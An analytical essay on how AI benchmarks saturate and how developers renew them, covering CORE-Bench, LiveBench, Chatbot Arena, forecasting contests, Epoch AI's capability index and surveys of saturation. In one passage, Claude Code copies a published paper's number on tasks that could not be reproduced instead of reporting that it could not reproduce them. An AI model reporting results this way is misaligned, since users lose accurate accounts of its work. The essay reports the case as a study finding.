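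High accuracy also makes an agent's confidence harder to evaluate. Nobody can test whether an agent recognises its own mistakes if it makes none. An agent that succeeds 93% of the time could match its stated confidence to its success rate, which is called calibration, by reporting 93% confidence after every task, but that wouldn't help the user decide which answers to check.

Some of these measures are already saturated. Rabanser and colleagues found only small gains in overall reliability over two years across 15 models and two other benchmarks. But most models already scored near the maximum for coping with tool failures and changes in data format. They still differed in how well they handled reworded instructions.

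Cost has no such ceiling, since a cheaper agent is always an improvement. But cost depends partly on pricing. When Dong and colleagues compared models in the same scaffold, the differences in cost mostly reflected the price per token and how much text each model produced.

Reliability is therefore most worth measuring on tasks that agents still sometimes fail. Nadgir and colleagues would probably agree, since they consider accuracy alone inadequate even before a benchmark saturates. Harder tasks cost more to build, but Tom Adamczewski argues on Epoch AI's podcast that the expense can be justified because knowing what AI can do becomes more valuable as AI becomes more powerful. Greg Burnham suggests publishing a few difficult tasks first, to find out whether models can already solve them before spending months on the rest. He also thinks a benchmark that is saturated on release is useful,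 because it quantifies progress that people had only sensed.

New tasks don't have to be much harder to reveal differences that CORE-Bench misses. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) gave agents 221 tasks based on 54 papers from several online archives, where the code is less tidy than on CodeOcean. Opus 4.6 in Claude Code solved 93.4% of them and GPT-5.3-Codex in Codex CLI solved 62.1%. GPT-5.3-Codex often failed because it couldn't deal with missing packages or file paths that existed only on the original author's computer. On CORE-Bench v1.1, the same two agents had scored 92.3% and 97.4%. The conditions differed, since Alizadeh and colleagues blocked web search, but a 31-point gap is hard to explain if both agents had mastered the skill.

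Their test also included ten tasks that nobody could reproduce because data or code was missing, and the right answer was to say so. Both agents got all ten right when they did not have the published paper. When the researchers provided it, Claude Code's success rate fell to 63%, because it tended to copy the number in the paper. CORE-Bench contains only papers that people have reproduced, so no new way of scoring it would have revealed this tendency.

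## Systems built over many benchmarks: renewed question sets and composite indices

CORE-Bench's developers learned more from a fixed set of tasks by measuring more than accuracy. Other developers assume that any fixed set will eventually stop being useful, so they build systems meant to last longer than the individual tests in them. Some keep replacing the questions so that models can't have seen them, and others combine many tests into one scale that remains usable after any single test has saturated.

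### Dynabench

Dynabench was a website where people tried to fool the best models of the time. *Dynabench* (Kiela and colleagues, 2021) presents it as a response to models that beat people on benchmarks but failed on simple examples. A participant might write a film review that the model was likely to misjudge, and see the model's answer at once. If the model got it wrong, other people checked that the mistake was real. The researchers collected these examples, trained a stronger model and started another round against it.

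A test built this way can't stay saturated for long, since each round starts from what the latest model still gets wrong. But the results are hard to interpret. If people fool one model in 20% of their attempts and its successor in 10%, the successor may be better, or the writers may be running out of ideas. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) adds that such examples can overweight rare cases and that writers may keep exploiting the same few weaknesses, much as Bowman and Dahl had warned. Most tasks on the site also had no human baseline at the time.

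*Dynatask* (2022) describes projects that other researchers later ran on the site, including a sentiment test from Stanford. Each finished round produces an ordinary dataset that ages like any other benchmark.

### LiveBench and LiveCodeBench

*LiveBench* (White and colleagues, 2024) bases its questions on recent maths competitions, research papers and datasets, and adds harder versions of older benchmarks. Every question has a definite answer, so a program can mark it and no AI judge's preferences affect the score. According to *Position* (2026), LiveBench changes about a sixth of its questions each month, so the whole set is replaced in roughly half a year.

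This schedule limits contamination but doesn't rule it out. Just after an update, the questions are zero to five months old. If they were public from the start, a model whose training data ended three months earlier could have seen about half of them.

The updates also make scores from different months hard to compare, especially because White and colleagues intend the questions to get harder. Two models that scored 70%, one in January and the other in July, may differ a good deal in ability. A fair comparison requires running both on the same edition, which is impossible once a company has withdrawn the older model.

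LiveCodeBench, which Jain and colleagues introduced in 2024, collects problems from programming contests and records when each one appeared, so evaluators can score a model only on problems published after its training data ends. They can also compare its results on older and newer problems to check for contamination. Jain and colleagues found that a DeepSeek model did much worse on problems published after the summer of 2023, which suggests it had trained on some of the earlier ones.

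Only problems published after a model's training data ends are usable, so the newest models have the fewest. If contests supplied 30 problems a month, a model whose training data ended two months ago would have 60. On a set that small, two equally good models that each solve about half the problems could score 18 percentage points apart by chance. Filtering by date also can't stop models from mastering contest problems in general. Artificial Analysis dropped LiveCodeBench from its index in January 2026.

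### Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena relies on its users for new questions. A visitor types any request, reads two anonymous answers, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. The site converts the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that model A beats model B depends only on the gap between their ratings, R<sub>A</sub> and R<sub>B</sub>:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R<sub>B</sub> − R<sub>A</sub>)/400))

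A model rated 100 points above another beats it about 64% of the time. Nobody has to write an answer key, and the ratings have no maximum.

New requests prevent models from memorising answers, but developers can still train for the kinds of requests voters make and the answers they like. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that models may overfit to the formats and subjects popular on the site. *The Leaderboard Illusion* tested this by training models on varying amounts of Arena data. Raising that data's share of the training mix from 0% to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a test made of similar requests, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but improved performance on other tasks little.

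Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of this data, while 83 models with downloadable weights together accounted for about 30%.

The study also found that Meta tested 27 private variants in the month before it released Llama 4. To see how much a company could gain from such testing, the researchers entered the same model twice under different names. The two copies got ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. A 17-point gap is unremarkable when the margins of error are about 20 points, but a company that can pick the higher score benefits from it. If 27 equally good variants had similar margins, the highest score among them would be about 21 points too high on average.

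The study's simulations suggest larger gains, but its figures are inconsistent. It reports about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another.

The Arena's organisers replied that they publish a score only for the model a company releases. They also objected to the simulations, comparing them to a claim that basketball's best shooter owes his record to being picked from a league of equally good players. They invited every developer to submit more models and denied that it was unfair if some submitted more than others.

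The organisers have a point about the simulations. If the variants really differ, choosing the best one partly means choosing a better model, so part of the gain is real. New votes after the release should also correct some of the gain that came from luck. But a variant that wins on the Arena may be better only at pleasing Arena voters. Meta, for example, entered an experimental version of Llama 4 that was tuned for conversation and differed from the one it released. An open invitation also doesn't undo the advantage of companies that already knew about private testing.

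Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked for Cohere, a company that competes on the Arena, but their experiment with identical copies doesn't depend on their motives.

### Forecasting contests

Asking about events that haven't happened yet is the surest way to keep answers out of the training data. In a forecasting contest, people and AI systems give probabilities for future events, such as whether a parliament will pass a law by a certain date. The organisers score these forecasts once the outcome is known.

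Metaculus, a forecasting site, usually compares two forecasters with the formula 100 × ln(p/q), where p and q are the probabilities they gave to the actual outcome. Suppose a professional gives an event an 80% chance and a bot gives it 70%. If the event happens, the professional gains 13 points on the bot. If it doesn't, the professional loses 41 points, because the bot gave that outcome 30% and the professional only 20%. Over many questions, forecasters do best by reporting what they believe.

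AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup in September 2026, AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. No AI had won the contest before. A single win partly reflects luck, especially when many bots enter, so a comparison between teams is better evidence. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Ben Wilson compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in spring 2026 but had been 20 points a year earlier.

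On the scale above, a 20-point gap means that the professionals typically gave about 22% more probability to what happened than the bots did. At 0.26 points, the difference is about a quarter of one percent. The bots have clearly improved relative to people, although picking the ten best would overstate their skill unless Metaculus had chosen them by their results on other questions.

A tie with professionals doesn't show how good either team is in absolute terms. Some events are nearly random, so even a perfect forecaster would often be unsure, and nobody knows the highest score the questions allowed. Contests also take months to produce a result. Once the outcomes are known, a later model can't take the same test fairly, because its training data may contain the answers. Comparing models from different years therefore relies on the human teams as a baseline, and those teams may improve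 too, perhaps with AI's help.

### Comparing models that never took the same test

New questions make it harder to follow progress over several years. Epoch AI estimates that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, and it built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to track progress over longer periods. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). Google DeepMind paid for the paper and two of its researchers co-wrote it, but according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index is an independent product.

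The approach resembles item response theory, which educational testers use to compare students who sat different exams. It assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark is

score = σ(α(C − D))

where σ is the S-shaped function in METR's time-horizon formula. C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the slope, which sets how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Rearranging the formula gives C = D + ln(p/(1 − p))/α for a model that scores p.

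Suppose an old model took only an easy test, a new model took only a hard one, and a third model took both. Both tests have a slope of 0.1.

| Model | Easy test | Hard test | Capability above the easy test's difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 73% | – | 10 points |
| Third | 88% | 27% | 20 points |
| New | – | 50% | 30 points |

The third model scored 88% on the easy test, which puts its capability 20 points above that test's difficulty. It scored 27% on the hard test, which puts its capability 10 points below that test's difficulty. The hard test must therefore be 30 points harder than the easy one. The new model scored 50% on the hard test, so its capability equals that test's difficulty, 30 points above the easy test's. The new model is therefore 20 points ahead of the old model, even though the old model has the higher percentage.

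This comparison depends on accurate test scores. If 5% of the easy test's answer key is wrong and no model gives those wrong answers, the third model has solved about 93% of the questions with correct keys. Redoing the calculation with corrected scores widens the gap between the old and new models from 20 points to 23.

A computer estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. The paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Only the differences between capabilities matter, so the units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets them by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

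The slope also shows how wide a range of models a test can tell apart. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares ARC-AGI with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. The two are equally difficult, but going from 20% to 80% corresponds to a rise of about 13 ECI points on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML.

### A record of 174

Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the index in November 2026, beating GPT-6 Astra's 169, according to Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with it a week later. A single score means little on its own, but differences between scores can be compared. According to Epoch AI, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon when the index launched.

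In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out two years earlier. Before that, and among later models that didn't reason at length, it had risen by 6 points a year. An earlier Epoch AI analysis split the data by date instead and also found that the rate had roughly doubled, from about 8 points a year to 15, starting in April 2024.

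The September trend line predicts a score of 168 for the best model in mid-November, with a 90% prediction interval of about 164 to 174. Fable 5.2 is about five months ahead of the line and at the edge of what Epoch AI would have expected. One such model is weak evidence that progress has sped up again. When Ho and colleagues tested their method for detecting accelerations on simulated data with no acceleration, it still falsely detected one 38% of the time.

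METR's results agree fairly well with the index. If 5 points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, a gain of 14 points a year would double it about every four months. METR's November estimate was 3.6 months. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* notes that both measures sped up in 2024, but that models could saturate both without reaching AGI.

ECI scores can change because Epoch AI recalculates them all together when it adds data. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 149.97 in the September data, about 3 points behind Gemini 3 Pro. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5* later gave the model a score of 152, 1 point behind, although neither model had changed. The increase was within Epoch AI's stated uncertainty, but anyone who quotes an ECI score should also say when they looked it up.

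### The Artificial Analysis index

Artificial Analysis runs a set of benchmarks itself and combines the scores into a weighted average called the Intelligence Index. When some of the tests stop being useful, it replaces them and publishes a new version of the index.

Changing the tests in an index can change a model's average score substantially. A model that scores 95%, 90% and 40% on three tests averages 75%. If the first test is replaced with one on which the model scores 20%, its average drops to 50%, although the model hasn't changed. When Artificial Analysis introduced version 4 of its index in January 2026, it removed MMLU-Pro, AIME and LiveCodeBench, and the top score fell from 73 to about 50. Version 5 followed in October, with HLE-Diamond among its tests.

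Claude Fable 5 scored 64.9 on the index in June 2026, according to Tokenfeed's *Claude Fable 5 arrives atop every benchmark it was tested on*. O'Shei (2026), in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, gives Fable 5.2 a score of 65 in November. These scores are nearly equal, but Anthropic's best public model gained more than 11 points on the ECI over the same five months, or about ten months of progress at the usual rate. Most of the disagreement probably comes from the harder tests in version 5.

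Within one version, the average has some advantages over Epoch AI's method. Artificial Analysis runs every model on the same tests under the same rules, and readers can see how each test contributes to the result. But to compare models across versions, Artificial Analysis has to rerun the older models.

Even then, it isn't always clear which model earned the score. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5's safety filters sent about 8% of the index's tasks to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting score is a fair measure of what a customer would get, but it probably understates what Fable 5 could do alone.

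The index also leaves out time and cost, as does the ECI. O'Shei reports that Fable 5.2 averaged 45 minutes and $26.54 per task, and generated almost four times as much text as the median model. A buyer might well prefer a model that scores a few points lower and answers in a minute.

### How much saturation an index can survive

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* calls the index "saturation-proof". The index can keep measuring progress after any single benchmark saturates, because the other benchmarks still distinguish between models. But it needs a steady supply of tests that the best models haven't mastered.

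In the example above, suppose a stronger model scores 96% on the easy test. The formula puts it 32 points above the test's difficulty. At 98%, it would be 39 points above, so two more correct answers in a hundred would count as half a year of progress. Epoch AI therefore includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%. This requirement gets harder to meet as scores rise, and the best score on the corrected FrontierMath Tier 4 is already 100%.

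The uncertainty has grown as models have improved.

| Model | Released | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

Fable 5's interval is more than twice as wide as o1's, partly because of how Epoch AI sets the scale. The two reference models have no uncertainty by definition, and errors grow with distance from them. A shortage of informative tests would also widen the interval, and the intervals alone aren't enough to distinguish the two causes.

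Very hard new tests don't solve this immediately. If nearly every model scores close to zero on a test, the scores give little evidence of how difficult it is, and Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest tests. Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, argues that developers know much better how to raise scores than how to build meaningful tests for the best models. If he is right, a composite index will eventually run short of such tests too.

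### One number for many skills

A single scale makes sense only if models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others, and they mostly do. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Even between benchmarks in different categories, the median was 0.68.

The exceptions follow a pattern. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on the coding test SWE-bench Verified than their overall capability predicted, and several did worse than predicted at identifying where a photo was taken. Google's Gemini models tended to do the opposite. Greg Burnham found a similar second factor in the data, a combination of strong coding with weak vision and mathematics that he named "Claudiness". Two models with the same ECI can therefore suit different buyers, as Hong's results for Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra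 suggested.

Epoch AI now publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with a mathematics score of 160 and a general score of 155 is better at mathematics than its overall level suggests. But Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* warns that these indices can't show whether mathematics is improving faster than other skills, because the method scales them all to the same level as the general index.

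### Choosing the tests

Someone has to choose the benchmarks, and Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their selection probably favours areas like mathematics and reasoning. The method can also accidentally give a test extra weight. If its owner split it into two halves of equal difficulty, the test would count about twice, even though the questions would be the same.

To test how much the choice of benchmarks mattered, they dropped some at random 100 times and recalculated the rate of progress. The rate was between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year in 95% of cases, and 0.55 for the full set. So the trend doesn't depend on a few particular tests. But a random sample of a collection that leans towards mathematics will usually lean the same way, so this check can't reveal a bias in the whole collection.

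To look for signs that developers had trained for particular tests, they also compared benchmarks that leading companies had reported publicly with ones that none had. Models seemed 0.12 units more capable on the reported tests, or about two and a half months of progress, but chance could easily explain the gap. A real effect of that size would have been hard to detect with only 19 benchmarks. Epoch AI says there is some evidence that developers of open-weight models optimise for benchmarks more aggressively. If so, the index would make those models look closer to the leading ones than they are.

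Such an index is poorly suited to renewed tests because its formula gives each benchmark one fixed difficulty. The paper's data nevertheless include LiveBench, whose questions are meant to get harder. Epoch AI could treat each edition as a new benchmark, but then LiveBench would count many times. Epoch AI leaves out Arena-style ratings because the method only works with scores between 0 and 1.

Companies can also build private versions. According to a third-party summary of Epoch AI's work, Anthropic adapted the code for internal use and added hundreds of benchmarks, most of them its own. Few models have results on both the internal and the public tests, so the two sets are only weakly linked, and scores on Anthropic's version can't be compared directly with scores on Epoch AI's.

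## What the cases share, and what predicts saturation

The benchmarks described so far are famous ones that people used long enough to saturate or argue about. Surveys of many benchmarks show how typical these cases are and can help us check common beliefs about what makes a benchmark last, such as the belief that a secret test lasts longer than a public one.

### A survey of 3,765 benchmarks

The largest survey, *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022), predates ChatGPT. It collected results for 3,765 benchmarks in language processing and computer vision from Papers With Code, a site where researchers logged scores. Only 51% of the benchmarks had results from three or more points in time, so nearly half had too few to show a trend. The most popular 10% of language datasets appeared in as many papers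 as the other 90% combined.

Ott and colleagues took 654 benchmarks with longer records and sorted their curves of best scores by shape. There were 1,079 curves because some benchmarks used several metrics. In 460 of them the best score rose steadily, in 378 it rose early and then levelled off, and in 241 it stayed flat for a while and then jumped. A curve that levels off may indicate saturation, but Ott and colleagues point out that methods may have stalled or researchers may have lost interest. Because some curves jumped after staying flat, it may be too soon to dismiss a benchmark whose scores have not yet risen.

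Missing data could also make a curve look flat. From a sample of 365 papers, the team estimated that the site held about a third of all record scores. Only 14 of those papers reported record scores, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from a fifth to three-fifths.

### An index of saturation

Akhtar and colleagues studied fewer benchmarks, 60 text-based ones in current use, but they defined saturation with a formula. It compares the scores of the best and fifth-best models, s₁ and s₅:

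R = (s₁ − s₅) / √((s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / m)

S = exp(−R²)

Here m is the effective number of questions, and R is the gap between the two models divided by its standard error. The index S is 1 when the models tie and falls towards 0 as the gap grows. An index from 0.01 to 0.3 counts as low saturation, 0.7 or more as high, and 0.9 or more as very high.

The study sets m to the square root of the number of questions, n. Its benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to hundreds of thousands, and if m were equal to n, the largest would hardly ever count as saturated. This choice has a large effect on the index. If the two models score 80.9% and 78.0% on a 500-question test, m is about 22, which gives a standard error of 12.1 points, an R of 0.24 and an index of 0.94. With m equal to 500, the standard error is 2.6 points, R is 1.14 and the index is 0.28, which would count as low saturation.

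The table gives the study's own worked cases, with the index recalculated for the full n in the last column.

| Benchmark | Questions | Gap in points | Index | Index with full n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | below 0.01 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | below 0.01 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | below 0.01 |

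MATH-500's top five models all score between 98.2% and 99.2%, yet the benchmark gets a low index if the calculation uses every question, which seems more correct. The index is low because even five equally good models rarely tie. If their errors are independent, the best and worst will typically land about 1.6 standard errors apart, which puts the index below 0.1. Using the square root of the number of questions corrects for this crudely, and it overcorrects on big tests. On a test of 10,000 questions, a gap of four ordinary standard errors would still give an index of 0.85, though chance would hardly ever produce such a gap.

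The index is therefore better for ranking benchmarks than for labelling them. When Akhtar and colleagues switched to the full n, the ranking changed little (a correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of the benchmarks kept their label. They say most moved only to a neighbouring label, though three of the five in the table moved further.

The index also doesn't measure how close the models are to the ceiling. The study's definition of saturation requires models to be near the ceiling, but the formula uses the best score so far as the ceiling, so any tight cluster of scores looks saturated. LiveBench gets a higher index than MATH-500, although the best models on LiveBench score only about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues describe LiveBench as a case of stagnation.

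### What the sixty benchmarks show

By this index, 29 of the 60 benchmarks show high or very high saturation. That count includes stagnant benchmarks and would be lower with the full n, so "about half" is a rough estimate at best.

Older benchmarks were somewhat more likely to be saturated. Of those more than five years old, 54.5% were saturated, compared with 42.9% of those released in the past two years, but this trend was not statistically significant. Age did have one of the most consistent effects in a regression that considered many properties together. However, age is only a proxy for other things, mainly how much models have improved since the test came out and how much practice developers have had with it. The selection of benchmarks may also hide part of the trend, because most had to appear in at least five developers' reports from 2022 or later, which would exclude many old tests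 that developers had already dropped.

Test size was the other consistent predictor, but the index is calculated partly from test size. If the two models in the example had got the same scores on 10,000 questions, the index would have been 0.77 instead of 0.94. Large tests do measure small gaps more precisely, but that was already known from statistics. Extra questions help only if models differ on them. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) describes a method that cut MMLU from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%.

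Expert-written benchmarks were less saturated than others of similar age, and the study names ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard as examples that had resisted saturation. The comparison is shaky because the crowdsourced benchmarks were older on average. MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond are also counterexamples. The study classes both as expert-written, but their saturation indices are 0.92 and about 0.88, the second calculated from the scores it lists. GPQA's carefully checked answer key is better evidence that experts help.

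The most surprising result is that private test sets had no detectable benefit. Akhtar and colleagues list this under "myth busting" in their presentation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Even if none of the four had been saturated, chance alone would have produced that result about 6% of the time. A simple comparison of saturated and unsaturated benchmarks was therefore very unlikely to detect a benefit, even if one existed.

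Keeping a test private makes memorisation harder, but it can't stop models from getting better at the task. FrontierMath's hardest tier was private and saturated anyway. Keeping tests private is still worthwhile, even if they don't last any longer, because saturation is more likely to reflect mastery on a private test than on a public one.

The result for open answers is based on more data. The study found no meaningful difference in saturation between 28 benchmarks where the model picks an answer and 31 where it writes one, and the two groups were similar in age. But "open" includes tests like MATH-500, where the model writes a short answer that a program can check against a key, so the finding is little evidence about work that people have to judge, such as reports or designs.

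### The cases side by side

The survey can't show why a particular benchmark lost its value. The table compares one test from each of the eight kinds. The last column names what replaced each test, and some of these replacements were already in use.

| Test | What a score first meant | What it came to mean | What ended its use | What the successor gave up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Skill at science questions that outsiders can't look up | Membership of the leading group | Leading models within 6 points of each other | Humanity's Last Exam: thorough checks of each answer |
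| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Skill at research problems with known answers | Near-complete mastery of such problems | 40 of 41 private problems solved | Open Problems: a percentage score and a known ceiling |
| SWE-bench Verified | Skill at fixing real bugs | A mix of skill, memory and guesses about hidden requirements | OpenAI's audit | FrontierCode: public tasks and cheap construction |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Working out a new rule from a few examples | The same, plus practice and computing power | Scores above 85% | ARC-AGI-3: comparability with earlier scores |
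| METR's version 1.1 | The length of task a model can do | Results on a few long tasks, and the choice of curve | Too few tasks that models failed | November suite: continuity, and timed people for most tasks |
| GDPval | An early sign of automation | Skill at self-contained tasks with clear briefs | Still in use, with 74% wins and ties by February 2026 | Epoch AI's staff tasks: breadth, with only 11 tasks |
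| Anthropic's AI-research tests | A failure ruled out a dangerous ability | Very little, since models without the ability also pass | Claude Opus 4.6 roughly reached the thresholds | Surveys and METR's investigation: results that others can repeat |
| CORE-Bench | Ability to rerun a paper's code | Quality of the scaffold and the grading | 95% after regrading | Cost and reliability measures: one simple score |

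Most of the successor benchmarks are harder to check or to compare with earlier results. To make a test harder or more realistic, developers usually gave up something that had made the old one convenient, such as a short answer key or public tasks.

### Which cause dominated

GPQA, FrontierMath Tier 4 and CORE-Bench saturated mainly because models mastered the tasks. In the last two, faulty tasks made scores understate what models could do until the tasks were fixed. Models also mastered Anthropic's AI-research tests, but those tests were easier stand-ins for a researcher's job, so mastering them didn't show that a model could do the job.

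Progress on SWE-bench Verified stalled mainly because of defects in the benchmark. Flawed tests probably caused most of the best model's remaining failures. The tasks in METR's suite mostly worked, but too few were long enough to measure the newest models. GDPval is still in use, and the main change was in how people interpreted its scores.

Optimisation probably mattered most for Chatbot Arena, where companies could test many variants and train on voters' preferences. It also seems to have contributed to the later scores on the ARC-AGI grid puzzles, but nobody can say how much, because a model that has practised on millions of similar puzzles may have learned a general skill, a narrow one, or some of both. Epoch AI gives a similar warning about the hardest problems in MATH, since many models have trained on mathematics that may overlap with the test.

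Contamination certainly happened, but it isn't clearly the main cause in any of the eight cases. In SWE-bench Verified, we can't separate memory from skill because nobody has shown how many points the leaked fixes added. Broken tasks also lower scores, which can partly cancel the gain from memory, so we can't infer the size of either effect from the total score.

Researchers could separate the causes only when they had evidence besides the total score. For GSM8K, they wrote new problems that matched the originals. For CORE-Bench, they read the agents' logs and corrected the tasks. FrontierMath had some problems that OpenAI hadn't seen. Planning such a comparison before launch would take less work than reconstructing one after a dispute starts.

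### The rising cost of new tests

People disagree about whether developers can keep replacing benchmarks. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, put the pessimistic argument into a formal model, in which the usefulness of a question is

d = φ(θ − c)(1 − z)

Here θ is the question's difficulty, c is the ability of the best models, and z, between 0 and 1, is how predictable the question has become to models or their developers. The function φ is highest when difficulty matches ability, so a question that every model passes or every model fails is worth little. As models improve, a fixed test runs out of useful questions and its developers have to write harder ones.

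Esposito and Zhang's conclusion that the cost of these questions rises ever more steeply is largely an assumption of their model. They argue that experts who can write such questions are scarce, citing data on more than a thousand professionals from micro1, a platform for expert labour. But a test can also get harder without rarer experts. MirrorCode uses bigger programs, and FrontierMath: Open Problems uses questions that mathematicians have already failed to answer.

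Their argument about who pays is stronger. Suppose a benchmark would cost $2 million to build and be worth a total of $10 million to the people who rely on it, but its developer would receive only a tenth of that. The developer would lose $1 million by building it, so nobody would build it without a grant or a sponsor. The sponsor may be an AI company with an interest in the result.

Some benchmarks have become much more expensive to build. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), a personal essay by a METR researcher, recalls that GPQA's cost of about $100,000 shocked many academics. Having two people complete each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours, and the essay puts the cost at over a million dollars, or more than $300 an hour, excluding the cost of writing the tasks.

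Running the tests has become expensive too. Running nine models once on nine agent benchmarks for Princeton's HAL leaderboard cost about $40,000, according to Hugging Face, and repeating everything eight times to measure reliability would cost about $320,000. Researchers could cut the computing needed for older language tests by a factor of 100 to 200 and still get nearly the same ranking, but for agent tests they can cut it only by a factor of 2 to 3.5.

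Benchmark developers may find it harder to get more time than to hire more people. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said in July 2026 that models would soon be able to "work for weeks or indefinitely", The Information reported. A test of such work could take just as long. New models can arrive less than three months apart, so a test that takes several weeks would use up much of the time before the next one. Building a test takes even longer. Tom Adamczewski says on Epoch AI's podcast that models had saturated many of MirrorCode's early tasks before the benchmark was released.

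### Epoch AI's reply

Greg Burnham, on the same podcast, calls the present almost "a golden age of benchmarking". Stronger models can attempt far more than weak ones could, so benchmarks can reveal more in total, even if they answer a smaller share of the questions people now have. He suggests judging the cost of benchmarks as a share of AI companies' revenue, which has also grown.

Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) gives examples of what is left to measure. One is whether a model gets better at a task by repeating it. Epoch AI tests this by having models play a long, campaign-style board game repeatedly, and as of August they had shown little or no improvement. Another is whether AI can guide a less skilled technician through repairing a factory machine. Epoch AI acknowledges that tests of AI research are harder to build, because the most important work happens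 inside companies and needs a lot of computing power.

AI can also help build the tests. Adamczewski guesses that it doubles his speed, though he notes that people are bad at estimating this. He also thinks a larger team could have finished MirrorCode much sooner.

Epoch AI seems right that there is plenty left to measure and that the industry has enough money to pay for it. A company that spends $50 million or more on training a model can easily afford a benchmark run that costs tens of thousands of dollars, but a university group may not be able to. The more likely danger is that good benchmarks will survive mostly inside the companies whose models they test.

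### How hard a new test should be

One proposed remedy is to start with a much harder test. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends launching benchmarks on which the best models score between 0.1% and 10%. It also cites Ofir Press, one of SWE-bench's creators, who suggests aiming for "-200%", a test so hard that a model three times better would still score zero.

A low first score doesn't guarantee that a benchmark will take long to saturate. ARC-AGI-3 started below 1%, but with OpenAI's own settings it saturated sooner than MMLU-Pro, which had started above 70%. A test also can't rank models if they all score zero, as Esposito and Zhang's formula implies. Developers who keep only the questions that models fail will collect questions with wrong answer keys, as happened with Humanity's Last Exam.

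### Showing an ability and ruling one out

The two sides are partly arguing about different uses of a benchmark. If the aim is to show what models can do, Burnham is right that a test can be useful even if models saturate it on release. If a model rebuilds a large program on the day the test comes out, the result is evidence of its ability.

The METR researcher wants benchmarks to show what models can't do, and a saturated test is useless for that. The essay predicts that if progress continues at the same rate, then by mid-2027 no benchmark from 2026 or earlier will be able to rule out dangerous capabilities.

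Harder tests in other fields don't solve this problem. GPT-6 Astra failed nearly all the Erdős problems in Epoch AI's first run, but a model doesn't need to solve such problems to help somebody build a weapon. A rule-out test is usually easier than the dangerous task, so models will tend to pass it before they become dangerous. Developers can delay this by making the test more like the real task, but that also makes it slow, expensive and sometimes unsafe to run.

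The prediction for mid-2027 may prove too pessimistic, since in September 2026 Anthropic could still point to weaknesses that ruled out help with novel weapons. But the essay also points out that if models do become dangerous, a better benchmark won't restore reassurance, because an accurate test will correctly fail to rule out the danger.
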